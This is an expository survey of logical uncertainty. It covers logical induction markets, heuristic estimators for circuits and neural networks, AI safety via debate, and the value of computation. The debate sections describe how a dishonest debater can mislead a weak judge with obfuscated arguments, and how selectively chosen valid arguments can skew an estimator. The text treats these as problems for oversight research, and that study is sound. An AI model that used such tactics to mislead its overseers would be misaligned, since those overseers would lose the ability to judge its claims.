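A program can run the method that Demski proposed in 2012, and its credences become coherent in the limit, but they aren't guaranteed to become sensible before proofs are found. Being right in the limit isn't hard by itself. For example, a program could give every sentence a credence of 0 and raise it to 1 on finding a proof. It would eventually be certain of every theorem, but until then it would be as wrong as possible about each theorem it had not yet proved.

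Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, like Hacking's, requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, which an agent uncertain about a remote digit of pi needs to know.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' proposal, *logical induction*, replaces the requirement of coherence at any particular time with the requirement that no betting strategy with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited money from the agent's credences. This weakens the Dutch book argument in much the same spirit as Hacking did.

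The credences become prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.30 is a price of 30 cents. The agent sets new prices every day and has to buy or sell shares at those prices.

Meanwhile, a slow process releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The agent's task is to anticipate this process by giving high credences to sentences the process will eventually prove and low credences to those it will eventually refute.

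Each trader is a program that works out a strategy every day, setting its orders according to the prices so far, including that day's. On day n, its running time can be at most proportional to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this *polynomial time* and use it as a rough standard of what is feasible. If the positions of the digits of pi being traded grow quickly enough from day to day, a trader doesn't have time to compute those digits.

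To value shares in sentences that nobody has settled, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings separately in every world that is still open. Each of these worlds assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with the theorems released so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so they are much like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds.

Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents each and 10 shares in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. After the theorem "A or B" appears, at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has made at least $5 without knowing which sentence is true.

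A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are unbounded, across all days and all worlds open on each day. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of credences that meets this criterion.

### A mispriced digit

Suppose that every day the market lists a new sentence, "this digit is 7", about a later digit of pi, and always prices it at 0.30. A trader who sells one share a day collects $3 over ten days. If about one in ten of the digits is a 7, the trader pays out about $1 over those ten days, for an average gain of about 20 cents a day.

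This strategy is profitable on average, but it isn't yet exploitation because the bets take time to settle. If a thousand of them are still unsettled, there is an open world where all of those digits are 7s and the trader has lost $700. As the digits get more remote, the number of unsettled bets and the possible loss both grow.

The trader therefore has to limit its open bets. It could wait to sell each share until fewer than ten of its earlier sales are unsettled, which puts at most $7 at risk at any time. It might wait a very long time between sales, but it still gains about 20 cents per sale, and there is always another sale to make. Its total gain has no limit, so a market that keeps this price fails the criterion.

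If the price were always 0.05, a trader could gain about 5 cents a share by buying. The price of each day's new sentence must therefore approach 0.10. The price of any single sentence still moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known.

The figure of 0.10 also assumes that no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern in the digits. A trader that could tell which digits were more likely to be 7s would profit from a flat price of 0.10, and the prices would have to start following the pattern. Such patterns seem unlikely, but nobody has proved that none exist. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in substantially fewer than n steps.

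### How to build a logical inductor

A market that meets the criterion is hard to build mainly because traders react to today's prices, and those prices must be set to allow for their reactions. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence, closely related to D, that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents, it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market.

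Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must then make no trade at some price in between, and the market can use that price. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

The same idea works for many sentences at once. If there is only one trader, we can define a rule that raises the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. This rule continuously turns one list of prices into another, so by a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer it has a *fixed point*, a list of prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

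A program called the *market maker* searches for prices close to this fixed point. On day n, it stops when it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. Since the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader's total gain never exceeds $1.

The market has to withstand infinitely many polynomial-time traders, however, so Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single *trading firm*. The firm lists every polynomial-time trader and adds the kth trader on day k. It makes a copy of that trader for each budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3, ...), shrinks any order that could take the copy over its budget in some open world, and then divides all of the copy's orders by 2^(k+b). These weights limit the firm's total loss to at most $2.

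Suppose that some trader could exploit the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to follow the same strategy unhindered, so that copy would also have unlimited gains. The firm would get a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 elsewhere, so its total gains would be unlimited too. But the market maker sets the prices against the firm's combined orders, so the firm never gains more than $1. Therefore no trader can exploit the market, and its prices are a logical inductor.

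### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, often by describing a trader who could make unlimited profits if a given property failed. For example, the price of a sentence must converge, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between two levels.

The prices are coherent in the limit, so the limiting credences are of the kind that Mercier and colleagues find unsatisfying, since no program can compute them. The advantage of logical induction is that its prices are also useful at finite stages.

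A logical inductor can learn a pattern before its individual cases are proved. For example, a program might take longer and longer to run but always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no proof from the axioms covers every input. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it by running the program might take a million days. The inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them. The inductor's credences in the three possible outputs also come to add up to 1, even when there is no way to tell which output is correct.

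Logical inductors also become well calibrated, so that about 80% of the sentences with credences near 0.8 turn out to be true. This holds only if the proportion of true sentences converges. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and that the sentences in each block are all true if a remote digit of pi, different for each block, is even, and all false if it is odd. The right credence in each new sentence is 0.5. But after a block of a billion true sentences, almost all the sentences given a credence of 0.5 will have been true, so the credences will look badly calibrated.

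Another guarantee, *non-dogmatism*, is that a sentence's credence never converges to 0 or 1 if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The credence can't converge to 0 because a trader could then spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some world that the axioms never rule out.

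Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain of a true general claim as it checked more and more of its instances. Logical inductors don't always do this, because they are non-dogmatic. If pi never contains a thousand 7s in a row but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor will never become certain of this, however many digits it checks. Sawin and Demski showed that no method that a program can approximate could satisfy Gaifman's demand while being non-dogmatic and even weakly coherent. Gaifman's demand seems the right one to drop, since no finite number of checks rules out a run of 7s later in pi.

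The guarantees also cover a logical inductor's trust in its own later credences, which matters for planning and has its own section below.

### Why the limit says little about one judgement

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is far too slow to use, because it finds patterns by trying every possible trader. It also has no way to prioritize particular questions, so someone who cares about one conjecture can't direct its computation there. They say it makes only weak progress on the problem of old evidence, because it gets better at finding patterns in old data but doesn't explain how a scientist comes up with a new theory like Einstein's. *ARCHES* adds that the theory of logical induction gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a given task will take.

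For someone with a decision to make, the biggest problem is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. The executor of the will discussed earlier needs to know whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. Over an endless series of such digits, a logical inductor's credences would approach 0.5, provided that the digits have no pattern it can use. But the executor has to assign one house based on one digit, and the guarantees don't ensure that the credence for that particular digit is close to 0.5.

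The criterion does not constrain a logical inductor's credences on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change these credences on finitely many days in any way, such as by setting them all to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. People will only consult a logical inductor on finitely many days, so the criterion alone is compatible with any credences they might find. On any particular day, the criterion allows a credence of 0.91 in the digit being 7, as Personal Probabilism did.

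This happens because exploitation requires unlimited gains, and no single mistake can provide them. If the market once prices a false sentence at 0.99, a trader who sells a share makes 99 cents and the opportunity is gone. The market's loss is the same whether the sentence is about an idle bet or about whether the calculations for a dam are correct. Someone living below the dam would care much more about that one error than about the long-run average.

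No program can work out, for every sentence, how long to wait before relying on the credence in it. Suppose a program could set deadlines for each sentence, such as a day after which the credence would always be above 0.9 if the sentence were provable, another for 0.99, and so on. The credence in an unprovable sentence would eventually miss a deadline, because by non-dogmatism it doesn't approach 1. If the sentence were provable, a search would eventually find the proof. By watching for both a missed deadline and a proof, we could sort all sentences into provable and unprovable, which is known to be impossible.

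A defender could reply that a single sentence belongs to many series, and that patterns in all of them influence its credence. A sentence about a program's output on input 32, for example, belongs to a series about its outputs on all inputs and to another about all the outputs it might have on 32. The algorithm, unlike the criterion, also gives a definite number each day. But that number depends on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed, and we can't tell whether it reflects the relevant patterns yet.

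Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation for their own theory of bounded reasoning. They write that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to offer on a claim like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They require only that an agent learn from repeated decisions.

Logical induction is easier to defend as a guide to designing reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Logical induction may prove useful in the same way, but that wouldn't help the executor decide how far to trust a particular credence.

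### Extensions and alternatives

Oesterheld and colleagues extend the approach from credences to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and estimates the reward it will get from each. It also considers hypotheses, each specifying an option and predicting its reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and can go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall well short of the predictions.

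Suppose that in each decision, one option pays $1 if some remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while the other pays a known amount that varies between decisions. A hypothesis that recommends the known payment and predicts its amount is always right, so the agent must learn to expect at least that much. A hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit and predicts 49 cents underestimates the average payment, so the agent must learn to expect at least 49 cents too. Since the agent can't keep expecting more than it gets, it has to learn to take the known payment when it is above 50 cents and bet on the digit when it is below, though it may choose badly for a long time first.

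The same theory handles a choice that no omniscient agent could make consistently. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent instead learns from experience that it gets 50 cents from the first option and nothing from the second.

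Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose a different kind of market in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They object that logical induction ignores the relationship between a general claim and its instances, assumes a set of axioms without explaining why we should trust them, and is hard to extend beyond formal logic. The last objection is debatable, since Garrabrant and colleagues describe a version that would predict the pixels of a webcam image along with mathematical sentences. But the objection about general claims applies to that version too.

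In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market, traders pay to play a game about a sentence. For example, when the sentence is the false claim that some number is at least as large as every number, a verifier names a finite set of candidates, and a falsifier then names a finite set of numbers to test them against. The falsifier can always win by naming a number larger than every candidate. Checking the claim only up to a million, or any other cut-off, would give the wrong answer, because the cut-off is at least as large as every number checked.

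The drawback is that a share's price no longer has to match a trader's credence that the sentence is true. A trader might be confident that a suitable number exists but not know how to find it, and so not want to play as the verifier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh relate this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires showing how to construct it. They also use Tarski's theorem to show that no computable rule for valuing shares can converge on the truth for all arithmetical sentences, so some compromise is unavoidable.

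*Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes a simpler bet, which pays out if someone has a proof by a deadline. If Alice stakes 50 that Bob won't have one in time and Bob stakes 10 that he will, the odds imply he has a 1 in 6 chance. These bets always settle, but their odds reflect how likely a proof is to appear, not how likely the claim is to be true. Bets on the 10^100th digit of pi would have a price near 0 for all ten possible values, because nobody expects a proof for any of them.

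*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) gives a less formal model, in which a mathematician has some degree of confidence in each of a network of statements linked by implication. Proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture, so a calculation can be informative even though its result was already determined. This is a plausible account of how mathematicians learn from special cases, but it doesn't test whether their confidence is justified.

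Logical induction is still used as a theoretical tool. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies it to programs that can read each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with a limited search either finds a proof in time or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could supply a degree of confidence during the search.

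That confidence would come from the success of past trading strategies, so it would be most useful where there is a long record of similar cases. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a different approach, in which an estimate depends on the available arguments about the particular quantity being estimated.

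## Judging a claim from arguments one could not have found

A proof lets people rely on reasoning they could not have produced. Few mathematicians could have proved the Four Colour Theorem, but a computer can check every line of its proof, and it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. Most useful arguments are not proofs, though. A mathematician who explains why a conjecture is probably true gives reasons that a later discovery might overturn. A bounded agent needs a way to weigh such reasons even when it could not have come up with them.

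### The presumption of independence

The *presumption of independence* is the rule of treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. Mathematicians already use this rule, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from their practice in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. For example, roughly one in every ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. To estimate how many pairs of primes up to N differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, we can treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs.

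The rule can fail badly. It predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1 as pairs that differ by 2, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. For primes that differ by 2, the known corrections are smaller and together raise the estimate by about 30%.

A small logic circuit shows how an argument corrects an estimate. The circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and another does if b and c are both 1. The final gate outputs 1 if exactly one of these two does. Each of the first two gates outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If we assume they are independent, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8.

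Then someone points out that both gates use b. When b is 0, both gates output 0, and so does the circuit. When b is 1, the gates copy a and c, which differ half the time. The right answer is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. In the slightly larger circuit that Christiano and colleagues use, the naive estimate is 30/64 and the right answer is again 1/4.

We could have tried all eight combinations of three inputs, but we can't try every combination of 256. Random sampling doesn't help if the circuit almost never outputs 1, because it would take about 2^256 samples to tell a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512. An argument about the circuit's structure can give an estimate much faster. If the circuit outputs 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated values are all 1, and each is 1 half the time, the estimate is 2^-256. If someone then shows that two of the values almost always agree, the estimate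 doubles.

### What an estimator should satisfy

A *heuristic estimator* is a procedure that turns a list of partial arguments into an estimate of a mathematical quantity. It always gives a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because they may support different estimates.

Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Once someone has proved that a quantity is at least 0, no further argument should lower its estimate below 0. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, nor should repeating or reordering relevant ones. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

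In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate is the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB is then 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of these four products must equal 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

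*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations implies that someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should raise it today. The paper's example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. A short calculation then shows that the first digit is 5, which raises the estimate of the sum to 90.5. Before the calculation, the estimator's expected value for its next estimate should have been 90.

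This condition is hard to use as a test, because an estimator could pass it by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The paper therefore also considers whether errors average out over a known collection of problems, but this approach faces a computational barrier. For one family of problems, about products of normally distributed quantities, the paper proves that finding an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

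### Estimates for neural networks

The most concrete recent progress is on neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, which also made the 2022 proposal. The algorithm passes a summary of the network's activity from each layer to the next. The simplest summary covers only averages, and more detailed ones add how pairs of units vary together, then groups of three or more, much as the correction for b added a correlation to the circuit.

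For a network n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to get a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough and the network's units compute polynomials. In tests on more standard networks, 256 units wide with four hidden layers, their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The advantage grew as the estimated outcome became rarer.

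Sampling can mislead because a network might behave well on every input that anyone tries and badly on others. In the example of the twenty digits, someone who checked only the first digit and extrapolated from it would guess 5 for the others too, for a total of 100. The centre's estimators would keep 4.5 for each unchecked digit unless an argument gave a reason to change it. This approach relies on the conjecture that such an argument exists whenever the presumption of independence is badly wrong. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version of that conjecture for a restricted setting.

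The networks in these tests have random weights, so they have learned nothing. Training gives a network structure that an estimator would need to take into account. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record this structure as training creates it and supply it to the estimator as advice. People might not be able to read this advice. The centre's *Competing with sampling* allows explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since only an algorithm has to use them. The judge would then be relying on an argument that no person had understood. The plan is mostly a hope so far, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the centre does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

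### Misleading with valid arguments

Even a good estimator can be misled by someone who gives it only valid arguments. The twenty digits add up to 78, and nine of them are 5 or higher. Someone who wants a high estimate can prove the values of those nine, which total 60, and leave out the rest. The estimator still counts the other eleven as 4.5 each, so its estimate rises from 90 to 109.5, much further from the truth.

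Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, however good the estimator. The estimator could discount arguments from a biased source, but only if it knew how the source had chosen them. It may be easier to bring in an opponent with the opposite bias, who would prove the values of the low digits.

### Why a weak judge can decide hard questions

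Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise powerful AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. In theory the judge can be far weaker than the debaters. A single debater can convince a judge limited to polynomial time that a puzzle has a solution by producing one that is easy to check. The problems a judge can decide this way form the class NP. The judge can decide more when an opponent can reply. As *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains, Irving and co-authors showed that with more turns the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

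The will that depends on the digit of pi in place 10^100 shows how this works. Suppose a program can find the digit in 10^100 steps, using little enough memory that the executor can read a full snapshot of it. Suppose also that the hospital and the school have lawyers with unlimited computing power. The hospital's lawyer says the digit is odd and hands over a snapshot of the program's memory halfway through. If the digit is even, either the program never reaches that snapshot, or it doesn't get from there to an odd digit, or both.

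The school's lawyer says which half is false. The hospital's lawyer then has to provide a snapshot from the middle of that half, and they repeat this until, after about 333 rounds, they are disputing a single step of the program, which the executor can check. If the hospital's lawyer has told the truth throughout, that step will be correct. If the digit is even, the school's lawyer can reach a false step by always picking a false half.

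The judge needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can decide a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

However, the school's lawyer has to know what the true snapshots are, which could mean running all 10^100 steps.

### Flaws that neither side can find

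Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments. A debater presents an argument that both sides know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw.

The standard example is a number x that is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and the RSA encryption system depends on how hard they are to find. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. That guess will probably be wrong, and the honest debater will then lose.

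The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because if x were prime, an honest debater could divide up the range in exactly the same way.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The judge still reads only a little of it. But for a large program, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works, which gives up much of the benefit of going straight to the disputed point.

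### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let the honest side say that it doesn't know where the flaw is. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. A human judges only the last and simplest claim. In each earlier round, Bob's probability for a claim should match what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. If there is a gap, Alice gains when she predicted its direction and loses when she predicted the opposite.

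Suppose Alice uses the ten intervals to argue that x is prime. Bob, who thinks x is not prime, can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error will be about 0.01. She can't earn much because she can't find a large error.

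Bob could also use this tactic against a sound argument. If a claim depends on 1,000 subclaims and all of them are true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. He then rejects the claim completely while being off by only 0.001 on each subclaim. To beat him, Alice needs an argument that still holds when the probabilities assigned to its subclaims are slightly wrong.

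Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being misjudged. The argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn this, at least one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be misjudged, so ρ is only 4. The method therefore suits scientific and legal evidence better than long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate.

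An honest Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up. She can then follow Bob's largest error from round to round until he contradicts himself or the judge proves him wrong. If she has no stable argument, she will lose even when she is right. Bob's protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so claims that can't be verified under the protocol tend to be rejected.

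That protection holds only on average over a collection of questions, and the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which could take exponential computation to find, so training would have to find him in some other way. A July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an error in how the earlier one defined stability.

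### A simpler protocol and the first experiments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In its protocol, Bob first checks how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors, and she loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, when most do not. She must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob will catch her at least a quarter of the time if he picks one of her supporting papers at random.

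If Alice nests three arguments of this kind, each based on 99 papers, Bob will catch her with probability at least 1/64. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. The guarantee holds for each question, whatever Alice does, and Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do substantially better on such arguments. An argument that depends on every step therefore still takes a lot of work to check.

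It is less clear whether training can produce debaters who play this well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

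Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used weak models and shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments. But their results show that a guarantee about ideal play does not ensure that training will produce ideal play.

Experiments with stronger models are more encouraging, though they test something simpler. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses problems in code, logic and mathematics to compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This fits the theory, which requires a judge who can at least decide the simplest claims correctly.

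### What a designer could learn about an objective

Suppose a designer wants to check the hospital's admission rules before giving them to the scheduling program. Alice claims that the program can always obey them. To refute her, Bob only has to mention the patient who arrives at half past midnight. The judge might never have thought of this case but can see at once that the program would have to break one of the rules. Debate is well suited to finding conflicts like this one.

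If Bob finds no such case, the designer learns less than if he had found one. The claim that the program never breaks a rule is false if it breaks one for even a single patient, so one mistake can invalidate an argument that goes through the patients one by one, just as it can invalidate a long proof. The claim that the program breaks a rule for fewer than 1% of patients is much easier to support if the true rate is far lower, because a few mistakes about individual patients wouldn't change the conclusion.

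For a powerful agent, rare failures may matter most. Heuristic estimation might help, since it did best on rare outcomes in the tests on random networks. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use it to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. But the estimator needs a mathematical function that defines which outcomes are good. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes finding one as the most neglected part of the centre's work.

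Debate relies instead on human judgement, which must be correct and unbiased, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. An honest debater can lose because the judge is wrong about whether one patient's wait was acceptable.

Both methods also depend on someone having worked out the relevant implications. Bob has less to do in Li and colleagues' method than in the 2018 proposal, since he only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims. But an honest Alice still has to know the answers. If neither lawyer can compute the remote digit of pi, Bob will give odd and even a probability of 0.5 each, Alice will be unable to show that he is wrong, and the executor will know no more than before.

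## Choosing when the consequences have not been worked out

An agent with a sensible credence in something it could work out must still decide whether to act now or think further. The standard theory handles this decision badly. Savage complained that it requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, however much effort that takes. He asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?", and Hacking opened his reply with this question. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, quotes Savage's own guess that it would entail paradox.

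### What a calculation is worth

Suppose a person can either take 60 cents for certain or take a bet that pays $1 if the binary digit of pi in place 10^100 is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues use this case to show how little the standard theory offers a bounded agent. The theory implies only that the person should take the bet if the digit is 1 and the 60 cents if it is 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each digit, the bet is worth 50 cents in expectation, so the sensible choice is the 60 cents.

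Suppose the person could have the digit computed first. If it turned out to be 1, they would take the bet and get $1. If it turned out to be 0, they would take the 60 cents. The person considers these results equally likely, so they would expect to get 80 cents on average, which is 20 cents more than if they chose straight away. The computation is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than 20 cents. If the certain payment were 95 cents, the computation would be worth only 2.5 cents. If it were $1, the computation would be worth nothing, because the bet could never pay more than the certain payment.

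A partial calculation can be worthless for the same reason. If a quick test would move the person's credence in a 1 to either 0.55 or 0.45, they would take the 60 cents either way. A test that moved it to 0.7 or 0.3 would be worth 5 cents, because they would take the bet half the time and expect 70 cents from it.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general version of this reasoning in 1967. Suppose an agent will learn which of several possibilities is true, conditionalise on what it learns, and then take the option with the highest expected utility. According to Good's theorem, it should expect to do at least as well as if it chose straight away, and better if something it might learn would change its choice.

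The proof is that whatever the agent learns, it can still take the option it would have taken anyway. That option's average value over everything the agent might learn equals its expected value now, so picking the best option in each case cannot lower the average.

Good's theorem applies when getting information uses no resources, but reasoning does use them. Pettigrew therefore compares the expected gain from reasoning with what the agent loses by doing it. If the gain is greater, the agent ought to reason, and we can criticise it if it doesn't. This answers the complaint that Hacking's approach excuses people who never think anything through. Watson, for example, could gain about 0.9 by reading the note in front of him and would lose only 0.001, so it would be irrational not to look.

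The rule also explains why we expect more of some people than of others. Pettigrew has derived de Morgan's laws (which relate "and", "or" and "not") about a hundred times, and so would be irrational to doubt them. A student who has just learned about truth tables might not be irrational to doubt them, because deriving them would take the student much more effort. Under this rule, we don't need a general way to separate blatant logical errors from subtle ones.

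A weakness of the rule is that agents judge the value of thinking by their own credences, which may be poor. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the remote digit is 1 would value the computation at only 0.6 cents, even if they had no good reason for that credence. A hospital manager who is almost certain that two admission rules never conflict will see little point in checking them.

An agent's credences may also fail to determine what a calculation is worth. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that the remote digit is 1, and 0.5 that a certain short program will output 1, but has never considered whether the program has anything to do with the digit. Running the program is worth 20 cents if its output always matches the digit and nothing if the two are unrelated, and the person's credences fit both cases. Pettigrew's rule requires reasoning only if it is worth the cost on every set of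 weights that fits the agent's credences, so this person has no obligation to run the program. That seems fair for one program, but it means that people who have thought least about how their questions are connected have the least obligation to reason.

### Thinking about whether to think

Working out the value of the remote digit took a little arithmetic, but the value of thinking can be much harder to calculate. A chess player with two minutes left should examine only the lines of play most likely to improve the next move. Identifying those lines also takes time, so the player has to decide how much time to spend on it. That decision takes time too, and so on without end.

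*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) explains how this regress affects attempts to define rationality for machines. A chess program might be guaranteed to find the right move but take 10^50 times too long. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, counting the cost of deliberation. On one reading, this means finding the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that finding this combination is often harder than the original problem. Real chess programs use rough substitutes, such as a limit on how many moves ahead they look. These work well, but there is no reason to think they are the best available.

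Any real agent has to end the regress by following some rule without first working out whether to follow it. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program a machine should run, instead of which action or deliberation is best on each occasion. Their standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to a given machine, environment and way of scoring what happens. Each program the machine can run leads to some behaviour in that environment, including periods when it does nothing because it is still calculating. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine scores higher. The score needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because the world carries on while the program runs.

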